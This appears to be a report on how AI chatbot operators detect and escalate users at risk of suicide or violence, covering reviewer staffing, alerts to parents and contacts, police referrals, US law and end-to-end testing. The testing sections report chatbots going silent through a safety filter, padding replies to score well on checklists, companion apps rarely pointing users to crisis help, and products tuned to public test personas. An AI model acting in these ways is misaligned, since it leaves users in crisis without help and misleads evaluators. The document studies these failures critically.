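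| What reaches a reviewer | Cases a week per million users | Reading hours | Reviewers per million users | Reviewers for 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag, at 99% specificity | 11,335 | 1,890 | 63 | about 50,000 |
| Every flag, at 99.9% specificity | about 2,350 | 390 | 13 | about 10,400 |
| Flags at 99% specificity where the user says yes when asked about suicide | about 1,580 | 260 | 9 | about 7,000 |

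The lower rows require less reviewer time partly because their assumptions are optimistic. Raising specificity usually means missing more people, and the last row leaves out the 270 people in crisis who would say no when asked. Still, in the table, the quality of the detector and a single well-placed question affect reviewer time far more than reading speed does.

These figures are averages, and people don't have crises at an even rate. At 99% specificity, 67 flags arrive in an average hour, enough to occupy 11 reviewers. If twice as many arrive late on a Sunday night and only 11 people are working, the queue grows by about 67 flags every hour, and a team of exactly 63 has no spare time to clear it. The operator therefore needs more staff at busy times and should review the cases that look most urgent first, while limiting how long any case can wait.

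Reviewers will also make mistakes. Each would read about 180 cases a week, of which roughly 21 would be real, and staying attentive is hard when nearly nine cases in ten are false alarms. If reviewers recognised 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 5% of the others, together they would confirm about 1,710 cases, and 29% of the resulting alerts would concern someone who was not in crisis. They would also dismiss 135 people who were in crisis. These rates are assumptions, but an operator can measure its own by having a clinician reread a random sample of confirmed and dismissed cases.

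### Telling a parent

A parent can be in the room within seconds, stay up all night and take a child to a doctor in the morning, none of which an operator can do.

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes an alert system for parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. If software detects possible thoughts of self-harm and reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text and push alert unless they have opted out. The parents don't get access to the conversations. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm, because it thinks "it's better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

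The alerts have since expanded beyond suicide. In July 2026 OpenAI began notifying linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for violating its policies on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), and in October it was working on a similar notice for paused accounts. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported in August that alerts about eating disorders would follow within weeks.

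According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, teenagers without a linked parent get the teen version's other protections but no parental alerts. This gap probably excludes many neglected children whose distress someone should know about. It also prevents alerts from going to some parents who are the cause of their child's distress.

For a child in an abusive home, an alert can bring punishment and end the one conversation in which the child felt able to talk. It can also expose a secret, because a parent who learns that a daughter is suicidal will want to know why, and the answer may be that she is gay or pregnant. OpenAI limits what it shares, which helps, but it can't control what the parent then asks her.

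Fear of an alert may also keep teenagers from saying anything. In a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 1997, Ford and colleagues played recordings of a doctor's visit to 562 California high-school students. Of those who heard the doctor promise complete confidentiality, 72% said they would come back, compared with 62% of those who heard that the doctor might have to tell someone about certain dangers. The students were only imagining a visit, and the results may not carry over to chatbots. Still, the ten-point drop is a reason to avoid a low threshold for alerts, although an honest warning need not drive most teenagers away.

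Before sending an alert, the reviewer should look for anything in the conversation that suggests the parent is dangerous. A family could also name a second adult at set-up, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, whom the reviewer could alert instead. If neither adult is safe, it may be better to alert a child protection service. Unless the delay would be dangerous, the chatbot should tell the teenager about the alert first and offer to help them start the conversation with the adult.

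### What happened when schools tried it

US schools have used monitoring software such as Gaggle and GoGuardian for years, with alerts that go to adults who know the child.

The results are mixed, and few studies measure them well. In 2023, researchers at RAND, a research organisation, interviewed school staff who believed that the software's alerts had helped them find suicidal students they would otherwise have missed. The researchers found hardly any evidence on whether the software reduces suicide or self-harm.

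The Associated Press reported in 2025 that school officials in Lawrence, Kansas, had judged almost two-thirds of about 1,200 Gaggle alerts over ten months to be non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework. The same article described a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee whom police arrested over a joke that the software had flagged. She was strip-searched and spent the night in jail. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospital examinations. Some of those examinations may have saved a life, but nobody can tell how many did without following up with the children.

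Monitoring also exposes private information. In a 2022 survey of students and teachers by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew, and 44% of teachers said that police had contacted at least one student at their school because of it. Several students could have reported the same incident, so the 29% is not the share of students whom the software outed.

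The schools' experience suggests that people can overreact even when they know the child, as the Tennessee girl's school did. An operator that alerts a school or a parent should therefore explain how uncertain its judgement is and suggest talking to the child before doing anything else.

### Telling a contact the user has chosen

Alerting a contact the user chose in advance avoids many of these harms, because the user has already decided who is safe to tell. According to OpenAI, an adult ChatGPT user can name one other adult as a contact, who must accept within a week. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

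The evidence for involving chosen people is promising but indirect. In a US trial, King and colleagues followed 448 teenagers hospitalised for suicide risk. Half of them nominated adults they trusted, and the research team taught those adults how to help and phoned them weekly for three months. When the researchers checked death records 11 to 14 years later, 13 teenagers in the comparison group had died of any cause, compared with two in the group with nominated adults. The numbers are small, and the trial had shown little effect on suicide attempts in its first year. The adults also had far more support than a link to a page of guidance. An operator could copy more of that programme by training contacts when they accept the role and offering them a person to call when an alert arrives.

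The wording of the alert may be too gentle. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that the message says the user "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages the contact to check in. The contact must open further details to learn that the user discussed suicide. Someone who saw only the first line at 11 p.m. might decide to call in the morning. If a reviewer has already judged the conversation serious, the alert should ask the contact to get in touch now.

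OpenAI could also let the contact reply to say whether they were able to reach Dana, so the reviewer would know whether to close the case or try someone else. A second contact would help when the first is asleep, on a plane or no longer friends with Dana.

ChatGPT warns users before it alerts a contact, so Dana could call her sister herself. That order is right for self-harm, but a user who threatens someone else should not get a warning, because it could give them time to act or hide their plans.

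These features cover only people who set them up. Anthropic's Claude, which is for adults only, relies on its crisis banner for self-harm. Any operator could easily improve coverage by offering such a feature when a user first mentions having a hard time. Someone like Dana might have accepted the offer weeks before her crisis.

### Sending emergency services

If Dana has already hurt herself and stops replying, a text to her sister may not be enough. An ambulance could save her life if someone knows where to send it.

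heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* raised this problem in 2025, asking whether OpenAI would contact police near the user or near its own headquarters. A 911 call from San Francisco reaches a dispatcher in San Francisco, so a reviewer would need the direct number of the emergency centre in Dana's part of Ohio. The chatbot could simply ask her where she is, and should do so early, while she is still answering.

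In 2017 Facebook began using software to find posts and live videos that suggested a risk of suicide. The software scored the text of posts and also looked for worried comments, such as friends asking if the person was all right. Trained reviewers then decided whether to show the user help or to call local emergency services. Facebook did not use the system in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. In November 2017 the company said the system had led to more than 100 welfare checks in a month. A year later Mark Zuckerberg said it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people.

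Those figures count visits but don't show how many of the people were in danger, how many died anyway or how many the visit harmed. Facebook published no outcomes that would show this. In December 2018 The New York Times described an Ohio case in which an officer located a woman after a call from Facebook. She denied being suicidal, but the officer made her go to hospital for an evaluation. Her denial may or may not have been true. After years of running the system, Facebook could have reported how often such visits helped. A chatbot operator should plan to collect that information from its first case.

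In the United States, the responder is often an armed police officer. The Washington Post found 178 cases from 2019 to 2021 in which police shot and killed the person they had been called to help. Welfare checks are very common, so the risk in any one visit is low, but there is no national count of them from which to calculate the rate. The risk is likely to be higher for someone who owns a gun, is psychotic or has reason to fear the police.

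Taking someone to hospital against their will can also do harm. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom doctors had evaluated for involuntary admission. Some doctors admit far more people than others, so the researchers could compare similar patients who happened to see doctors with high or low admission rates. Among patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not, admission roughly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. The result doesn't apply to people whom every doctor would admit, but it is relevant here because welfare checks based on uncertain flags would produce many doubtful cases.

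Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls to the crisis line that later became 988, all from people at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in about three-quarters of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's agreement in about a quarter. A reviewer who can't speak to the user can't seek that cooperation, and would have to send help in cases that a counsellor could have resolved by talking.

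An operator should therefore contact emergency services only when a case meets the strict threshold set out earlier. It should then ask for an ambulance or, where available, a mobile crisis team (a pair of mental health workers who visit people at home). The reviewer should tell the dispatcher what the user wrote and whether anything suggests a weapon, rather than give a label such as "high risk".

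OpenAI has been reluctant to contact the police or emergency services about self-harm. In August 2025 it was not referring such cases to the police, and in September it was still working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if it could not reach a parent. Sam Altman called contacting them "very reasonable" for minors, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. In its April 2026 statement, OpenAI committed to notifying the police only about harm to others. Not contacting the authorities makes sense for most adults who mention suicide, but it leaves reviewers with no clear instruction when a user without a trusted contact is dying.

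### Reporting a threat to the police

When a user threatens to kill someone, the police can find the intended victim, take away a gun or make an arrest, which a friend can't do. The potential victim has not agreed to accept any risk to protect the user's privacy, so the threshold for alerting the police can be lower than for suicide.

OpenAI changed its criteria some time before February 2026. O’Leary wrote only that the company had brought in outside experts "several months ago".

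| | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the case | A small team trained on the usage policies | Trained reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases |
| What justifies a report | An imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | An imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
| Whether the user must mention a target, means and time | Not stated | No |
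| What OpenAI then does | It "may refer" the case | It notifies the police |

OpenAI's newer criteria require less evidence, but the danger must still be imminent. OpenAI says these criteria would cover the Tumbler Ridge account, which it banned eight months before the attack, so it must now interpret "imminent" more loosely than the word suggests. It would be clearer to drop the word and ask how likely serious violence is, how bad it would be and whether a report could help prevent it.

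Bauer defends a strict test. She told Q107 that a lower threshold would produce false positives and stigmatise people, but that one set too high would miss real threats. How to balance these risks depends on numbers that operators have not published.

After the shooting, OpenAI promised Canada that it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police forces and regularly check the thresholds it uses to detect violence. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* reported in March that the company would also include Canadian privacy, mental health and police experts in its review of high-risk cases in Canada. A local expert can recognise a place name or a threat that a reviewer in California might miss.

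OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals from July to September 2026, or about 15 a week. That is few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, which suggests that the threshold is still high. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure and did not break the total down by country, type of threat or outcome. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt "violent plots". Its first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, may include data to support this, but the company has not committed to publishing particular figures.

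In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and described where she spent her time. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted local investigators. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to the South Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). His lawyer said he had never owned the guns he claimed to have bought. OpenAI's decision to tell the FBI looks justified even if he had no guns, because the threat was specific and repeated.

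A Brazilian case is harder to judge. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He denies guilt, and spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. According to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer complained that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the investigators couldn't tell whether the farmer had raised the violence himself or was answering the chatbot. An operator that reports a threat should include both sides of the relevant exchange.

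That report went from OpenAI to the FBI, then to Brazil's justice ministry, and then to the local police. This route may be fast enough for a plan that develops over two months, but it would be far too slow for an attack planned for the same evening.

Anthropic has also reported users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. Six weeks after that, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office and later wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers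 read them, and the company told the police. The sheriff said the woman had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. She faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

Brinsa accepts that Anthropic may have been right to report both, but objects that the company's policies permit such reports without setting out who decides, how quickly or by what standard. The delay over that weekend in August shows why the policies should cover speed. If the threat was credible enough to report on Tuesday, it was already credible enough on Friday night, unless nobody had read it by then.

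Of the four people in these cases, only the financial analyst is known to have been convicted. Companies and reporters also hear more about reports that lead to an arrest than about those the police find to be mistaken. The cases show that operators can find some serious threats, but not how often their reports are mistaken.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes making operators report more. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he argues that a low reporting threshold would expose users to police investigations "or worse", and that the same rule would logically extend to emails and documents stored online. He wants companies to publish their standards and how many disclosures they make each year. Owen and Hayes also warn against putting reporting first, because it can distract from how companies design their chatbots. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*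 records a related worry about how far the state should compel private companies to work for it.

These are good arguments against a broad duty to report anything suspicious, but they are much weaker against reporting conversations with a named target and a stated plan. It would help in both cases to publish data, and each operator should publish how many conversations it flagged, reviewed and reported, and what the police found. Without the police findings, readers can't tell whether a rise in reports means that an operator has become better at finding danger or just more cautious.

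In October 2026, OpenAI also announced two measures that stop short of reporting a user. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when the user seems fixated on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Bot Mutiny notes that the company has not defined the warning signs. Every chat ended this way should go to a reviewer, since otherwise the software would cut off a possibly violent person and nobody would learn why.

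### What the law lets an operator disclose

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act is the main federal limit on when companies that carry or store messages for the public may disclose the messages' contents. Courts have not settled whether the Act covers every chatbot, so a cautious operator will assume that it covers its own.

Under the Act's emergency exception, a company may disclose messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's policy on government requests uses almost the same test, requiring "a good faith belief" in an emergency involving such a danger (OpenAI, 2026).

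"Any person" includes the user, so the law lets an operator send Dana's messages to the police to save her life. OpenAI could therefore have referred self-harm cases, but in 2025 it decided not to, for privacy reasons. The law also protects an operator that makes a mistake in good faith. The operator does not have to be certain there is an emergency, but it should be able to show why it believed there was one.

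The exception fits a distant danger less well. If a reviewer thinks someone might attack a school in the next year, it is harder to argue that disclosure can't wait. OpenAI seems to have adopted a looser reading of "imminent", which may therefore bring it closer to the limit of what the Act allows. The company might instead rely on its terms of service as the user's consent, but few people read them, and a court might not accept that a user had agreed to the disclosure.

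The emergency exception covers disclosures only to government bodies, so it doesn't apply to alerts sent to a sister or roommate. An operator would normally need Dana's consent to send the contents of her messages to a friend, and she gives that consent by naming a trusted contact. Alerts that reveal less pose a smaller legal problem. State privacy laws may further limit the sharing of health information.

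The federal health privacy rules (HIPAA) mostly don't apply, because they cover doctors, insurers and the companies that work for them. They could cover a mental health app that treats patients through a clinic, but they too allow disclosure to prevent a serious and imminent threat.

Canadian law also permits disclosure without requiring it. Q107 reports that companies may tell the authorities if they believe there is a risk of significant harm or that someone will break the law. Privacy law therefore did not prevent OpenAI from reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025.

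Police can also make the first contact, for example when a family reports someone missing and officers ask an operator for help. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In the previous six months it received ten and disclosed data in one case. These figures don't include the referrals that OpenAI starts itself, and it made far more of those in a single quarter.

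Users may not learn at the time that their information has been disclosed. Anthropic tells people when a government asks for their data, unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency, such as an imminent risk of serious harm. An operator can reasonably wait to tell the user while doing so might endanger someone. Once the danger has passed, the operator should tell the user what it disclosed and why, and let them correct the record.

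### Whether operators have a therapist's duty to protect

Many people who want operators to report threats compare operators to therapists. The comparison draws on a case from 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and Poddar killed her two months later.

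In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police, or taking other steps. California later passed a statute limiting the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and therapists can meet it by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. Laws in other states vary, and some permit a warning but don't require one.

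Parts of the reasoning apply well to a chatbot operator. A reviewer who has read a detailed threat against a named person knows something that could save a life, and can act on it with little effort. The victim is in as much danger as if the threat had been made to a person. Telling the police may not be enough, however. In this case, Berkeley's campus police knew about Poddar, but Tarasoff still had no chance to protect herself. When an operator can identify the person under threat, it should ask the police whether they have warned that person.

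Other parts don't carry over. The court based the duty on the special relationship between a therapist and a patient. A therapist has met the patient, is trained to assess danger, and can ask another question, arrange more sessions or start a hospital admission. An operator has a transcript from one of hundreds of millions of users, and may not be able to identify that person. A therapist who worries about two patients a year can think carefully about both, but a rule that an operator "should have known" about danger would cover every message its software scanned, and most of the software's flags are false alarms.

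Therapists also usually explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session. Dana has probably never read the equivalent page in her chatbot's privacy policy. An operator that wants to act like a therapist in an emergency should tell users, where they will see it, that a person may read their messages and alert someone.

The analogy is weakest for suicide, where people most often want to use it. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend Tarasoff to a psychiatrist who had not warned a patient's parents that she was suicidal. The court was concerned that a duty to warn would damage the confidentiality that treatment depends on. Therapists do have a duty to treat suicidal patients with proper care, which can mean more frequent sessions or a hospital stay. The closest equivalent for an operator is a safe reply and a good route to a counsellor.

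There is some evidence that a strict duty to warn can backfire. Edwards (2014) compared US states before and after they adopted such laws and found that a mandatory duty was associated with about 5% more homicides. The estimate is uncertain because state homicide rates change for many reasons. Patients may hide violent thoughts if they expect their therapist to report them, or therapists may avoid patients who seem dangerous. Chatbot users can hide their thoughts even more easily, by opening another app, and an operator can avoid learning of danger by not looking for it.

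A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It would begin when a human reviewer has read a serious threat against a person or place the reviewer can identify, and it would require reasonable steps, which might include calling the police. Operators could escape this duty by employing no reviewers, so the law would need a separate rule requiring them to look for such threats with reasonable care. The operator would keep more discretion for someone like Dana, who threatens only herself, because telling the wrong person could make her less safe.

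## Testing whether the pathway works from end to end

If Dana's chatbot recognises the danger in her second message and shows her the 988 number, its reply will pass most safety tests. It will pass even if the button doesn't work on her phone, or if nobody answers and she gives up. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. The test grades only the model's text, not pop-ups or any human escalation outside the conversation.

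A pathway can lose people at every step, and the losses multiply. Suppose 1,000 users are in imminent danger.

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The system recognises the danger | 90% | 900 |
| The screen shows a working link to a crisis line | 95% | 855 |
| The user taps it | 35% | 299 |
| A counsellor answers | 86% | 257 |

The first two rates are invented. The third is close to a result from the Netherlands. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) studied people with severe suicidal thoughts who were reluctant to contact the national helpline. About a third of those who finished the study followed a link to the helpline. The fourth is the share of calls that local centres answered nationwide, based on the state figures in the 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report June 2026* (2026).

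The reply would pass a test in about 86% of cases, but only 26% of these users would reach a counsellor. A flawless model would raise that to 30%, while getting half of the users to tap the link would raise it to 37%, so this operator should improve the offer of help before improving the detector.

### A measure for each step

| Measure | Formula | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | People in crisis whom the system did not flag ÷ all people in crisis | Clinicians' reading of a sample of unflagged conversations |
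| False alarms | Flagged people who were not in crisis ÷ all flagged people | Clinicians' reading of a sample of flagged conversations |
| Time to a human | Time of the human's first action − time of the first message that showed the crisis | Matching clocks at the operator and the crisis line |
| Share connected | People who reached a live responder ÷ people whom the system offered one | Taps from the operator, answered contacts from the crisis line |
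| Drop-out | People who accepted the offer but left before anyone answered ÷ people who accepted | The same, plus the time at which each person left |
| Outcome of notifications | Notifications after which someone reached the user ÷ notifications sent | A reply from the contact, parent or police |

The operator should calculate time to a human separately for live responders and human reviewers.

Missed cases are the hardest to count. In the earlier example, the detector left 988,665 of every million users unflagged, and 150 of them were in crisis. A clinician who read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users chosen at random would expect to find one or two in crisis. The operator can find more by reading mainly conversations that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should still read some low-scoring conversations, because they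 include the crises the detector is worst at recognizing.

In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) studied software that detects crises in patient messages at a US telehealth company. They could count the crises it missed because staff also reviewed the messages it did not flag. In October 2022 the software caught 97.5% of the crises among 102,471 messages, and 66% of its flags were correct. Four of the 17 crisis messages it missed never reached the main classifier because the keyword filter that screened messages first lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive".

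The same study shows how much the choice of test messages affects a score. The system's specificity was only 12% on an earlier test set, in which a third of the messages were real crises, compared with 97% in live use. The researchers took the harmless messages in that test set from the week before a patient's crisis, so many of them sounded like crisis messages.

A user's denial of being in crisis is useful but unreliable evidence of a false alarm. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reported on Koko, an app where people support each other anonymously. Koko's software flagged 1,580 users, of whom 281 replied that they were not in crisis. Among those 281, 41% of the people who answered a later survey said they had used a crisis service. An operator that counted every denial as a false alarm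 would therefore overestimate its detector's false alarm rate, and might raise the threshold because of that error.

The measured time to reach a human depends on when measurement starts. Before the telehealth company introduced its software, responses to chat messages took more than nine hours on average. Afterwards, the median time from a patient's message to a crisis specialist's assessment was between 8 and 13 minutes, depending on the day. The specialists took about a minute or less, and the rest of the time passed before the alert reached them. If the company had measured from the alert, it would have reported a response time of about one minute and missed the roughly ten minutes before it.

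Crisis lines' average wait times have a similar problem. According to SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, 988 starts timing only after the caller has chosen a service from the menu. The average also includes only answered contacts, so it leaves out anyone who gives up after ten minutes. A better measure for a pathway is the share of all those seeking help who reach a human within, say, five minutes.

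An operator should ask the crisis line for an answer rate that combines local and backup centres, because it does not matter much to the caller which centre picks up. According to the 988 Lifeline, Texas centres answered 70% of the calls routed to them in June 2026, and another 11% moved on to the national backup centres. If the backup centres answered all of those, 81% of calls were answered.

Drop-out includes people who lost patience as well as people who felt better or called a friend instead. It also misses anyone who left before the system made an offer. These early departures are worth counting too, because Judd found that a model invited less conversation as the signs of risk increased, and a user who feels dismissed may leave before seeing the link.

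### Tests that use whole conversations

VERA-MH uses one language model to play the user and another to grade the conversation. Clinicians helped design 100 simulated users, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Each simulated user has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot being tested. The grader then answers up to 35 questions about whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and was clear about the limits of AI. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that the automated grades agreed with clinicians' grades about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. Clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users were.

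Belli and colleagues told the simulated users to end the conversation if they expected to learn nothing more, and many left in apparent frustration. This roughly imitates drop-out, but it can't replace data on real users.

For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and approved a checklist for each. The researchers tested 25 models, and the median model met 71% of the weighted criteria. In 35% of the conversations where a model had fully recognised a crisis, it still missed at least one of the steps towards help that the clinicians wanted.

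The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that 94.5% of the conversations still offered some route to a human. Often the reply was too general or left out a step, such as a safety plan. In 21% of the longer cases, the model had offered a route earlier but not in its final reply, which is harmless if the user saw and remembers the earlier offer.

Replies did not get better as the user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it. Scores were lower in conversations with several messages than in single exchanges, but nearly all the longer ones had only three user messages. The researchers also tried to find the turn at which a conversation went wrong, but gave up because the clinicians agreed with each other little more often than they would have by chance.

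Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whole products in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. They held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with the public versions of Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants. The companion apps referred users to crisis help far less often than the general assistants did (5.4% against 82.9%). Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, but 82.5% of them contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

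Three Character.AI personas got worse at recognising danger as it became more explicit. They fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17% to 28% of those about a plan. The ChatGPT Health banner also became less reliable as the danger became more explicit.

The study relied on one AI grader. Six experts approved the definitions the grader used but did not check its grades. The simulated users came from Singapore, and some wrote in Singlish, the local form of English, so the rates may differ elsewhere. The researchers tested the products between May and July 2026, and operators may have changed them since.

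Human role play is slower than testing with simulated users but avoids some of their oddities. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the company Mpathic had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, and again found that chatbots were weaker when the risk was less explicit.

Even Liao and colleagues, who used live products, stopped at the chatbot's words. None of these studies pressed the link and timed the answer.

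### A worked test plan

An operator can test the pathway with simulated conversations and smaller drills that involve people, but it first has to write down what counts as a failure at each level of risk. For imminent danger, that might be any conversation in which the next reply doesn't give the user a working way to reach a live responder, or in which the case doesn't reach a reviewer's queue within a minute. If the user is at no risk, flagging the conversation counts as a failure.

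If a test has no failures in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

If a system passes all 300 trials, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.0%, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. One failure in 300 raises the bound to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

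The simulated part of the plan covers:

- four levels of risk: none, passive thoughts, active thoughts, and imminent danger
- three lengths: 5, 30 and 150 user messages
- two languages: English and Spanish

This makes 24 combinations, so the operator needs 7,200 conversations at 300 each. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one provider with VERA-MH at about $220, or $1.10 per conversation. At that price the whole set would cost about $8,000, although the 150-message conversations would cost more. The operator could afford to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the detector or the banner.

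The conversations should run through the real app on test accounts, with every detector and banner switched on. The choice of model to simulate the user also matters. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compared six models in that role, and five experts rated their realism without knowing which model was which. An operator could do the same, ideally with raters who have been in a crisis themselves.

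Suppose 12 of the 1,800 conversations about imminent danger fail. The overall failure rate is only 0.7%, but if nine of the 12 are long conversations in Spanish, that group's rate is 3%, with an upper bound of about 5%. The operator should fix the problem and run new conversations, because repeating only the nine that failed would show little about whether the pathway will work for the next user.

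The no-risk group needs more trials than the others. Even if none of its 1,800 conversations triggers a flag, the false alarm rate could be as high as 0.17%. In the earlier example, more than half of the flags would still be wrong at that rate. Ordinary conversations from users who have agreed to research would enlarge this group at little expense, and would include jokes and song lyrics that nobody thought to simulate.

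Running many trials is easier than making them independent. If the operator writes 100 scenarios and runs each three times, a model that mishandles a scenario once will probably mishandle it again. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, 300 conversations provide about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the bound doubles to 2%. The bound also applies only to people who resemble the simulated users.

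The second part is a drill with the crisis line, which must agree to it first. Sending thousands of invented crises to 988 would delay real callers. Sixty test contacts, spread over nights, weekends and both languages, would be enough to check the connection. The tester would identify the drill as soon as a counsellor answered, so each contact would take three minutes of a counsellor's time, or three hours in total. If every connection worked, the upper bound on the technical failure rate would be about 5%. Waiting times are better measured from the line's own records, which cover far more contacts.

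For the third part, the operator adds 200 invented cases to the reviewers' queue over several weeks, half of them serious. Reviewers know that some cases are tests but not which ones. Reading all 200 takes about 33 hours at ten minutes each. The operator learns how long cases wait, how often reviewers dismiss a serious one, and whether anyone is on duty to approve an alert at 4 a.m. on a Sunday. The system must block any real call to the police about an invented user.

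Finally, 100 pairs of volunteers could test the notices to trusted contacts. Each contact would agree to receive one alert, clearly marked as a test, at an unexpected time and then try to reach the other person. Contacts may respond more slowly to a test than to a real emergency, but the test would still reveal alerts that went to a spam folder.

### How a good score can hide a bad pathway

A test that checks only whether a model avoided harmful text will pass blank replies. Rein and colleagues gave blank replies a score of zero. They found that one model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter blocked 34% of conversations in which a user became increasingly agitated, but less than 1% of those about planning suicide.

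Long replies can also score higher than they deserve because they have more chances to satisfy a checklist. The top model in *DistressBench* wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and fell to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. Dana is unlikely to read 747 words after her second message, so she could miss a crisis number at the bottom.

An operator can improve some measures by helping fewer people. Flagging only the most blatant messages lowers the share of false alarms, and offering a counsellor only to users who ask for one raises the share of offers that lead to a connection. Operators should therefore report each of these measures with another that shows how many people were missed, and use the total number of people in crisis as the denominator wherever they can estimate it. The annual referral counts that some states require have no such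 denominator.

Developers can also fit a product too closely to a test. Spring Health, which helped to develop VERA-MH, scored its own AI at 82 out of 100 and reported that it had outperformed general-purpose chatbots. The score had risen after the company used earlier results to change its protocols. That is a sensible use of a test, but it makes the score weaker evidence about users whom the test doesn't include. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that developers could tune a product to the 100 public personas, or report only their best results. Results from an outside tester using unseen scenarios would be more convincing.

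### Reviewing an incident

When a user dies, is badly hurt or attacks someone, the operator should reconstruct a minute-by-minute timeline showing the first sign of danger, each flag, what appeared on the screen, whether the user tapped a link, who read the case and whom they told. At each point, reviewers should ask what information the system or employee had, what they could have done and what the rules required. At Tumbler Ridge, asking what the rules required would have led reviewers to the threshold rather than to individual staff.

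The team should then replay the conversation through the current system many times, because a language model can respond safely once and badly the next time. A repaired system should pass several hundred variations of the case, and these should stay in the test set permanently. The operator also needs to search for other users in the same position, because the system may have missed other cases that never reached the news.

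Someone outside the team that built the pathway should lead the review, and a clinician should take part. Lawyers will want to limit what the company writes down, particularly after a death, so the company has good reason to decide in advance what it will record and what it will share with the family or a regulator.

Operators should review near misses as well as deaths, because the deaths they learn about are a small and unusual sample. If Dana had reached a counsellor only because her sister happened to call, operators could find the same failure in the pathway without anyone having died.

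### What privacy lets an operator learn

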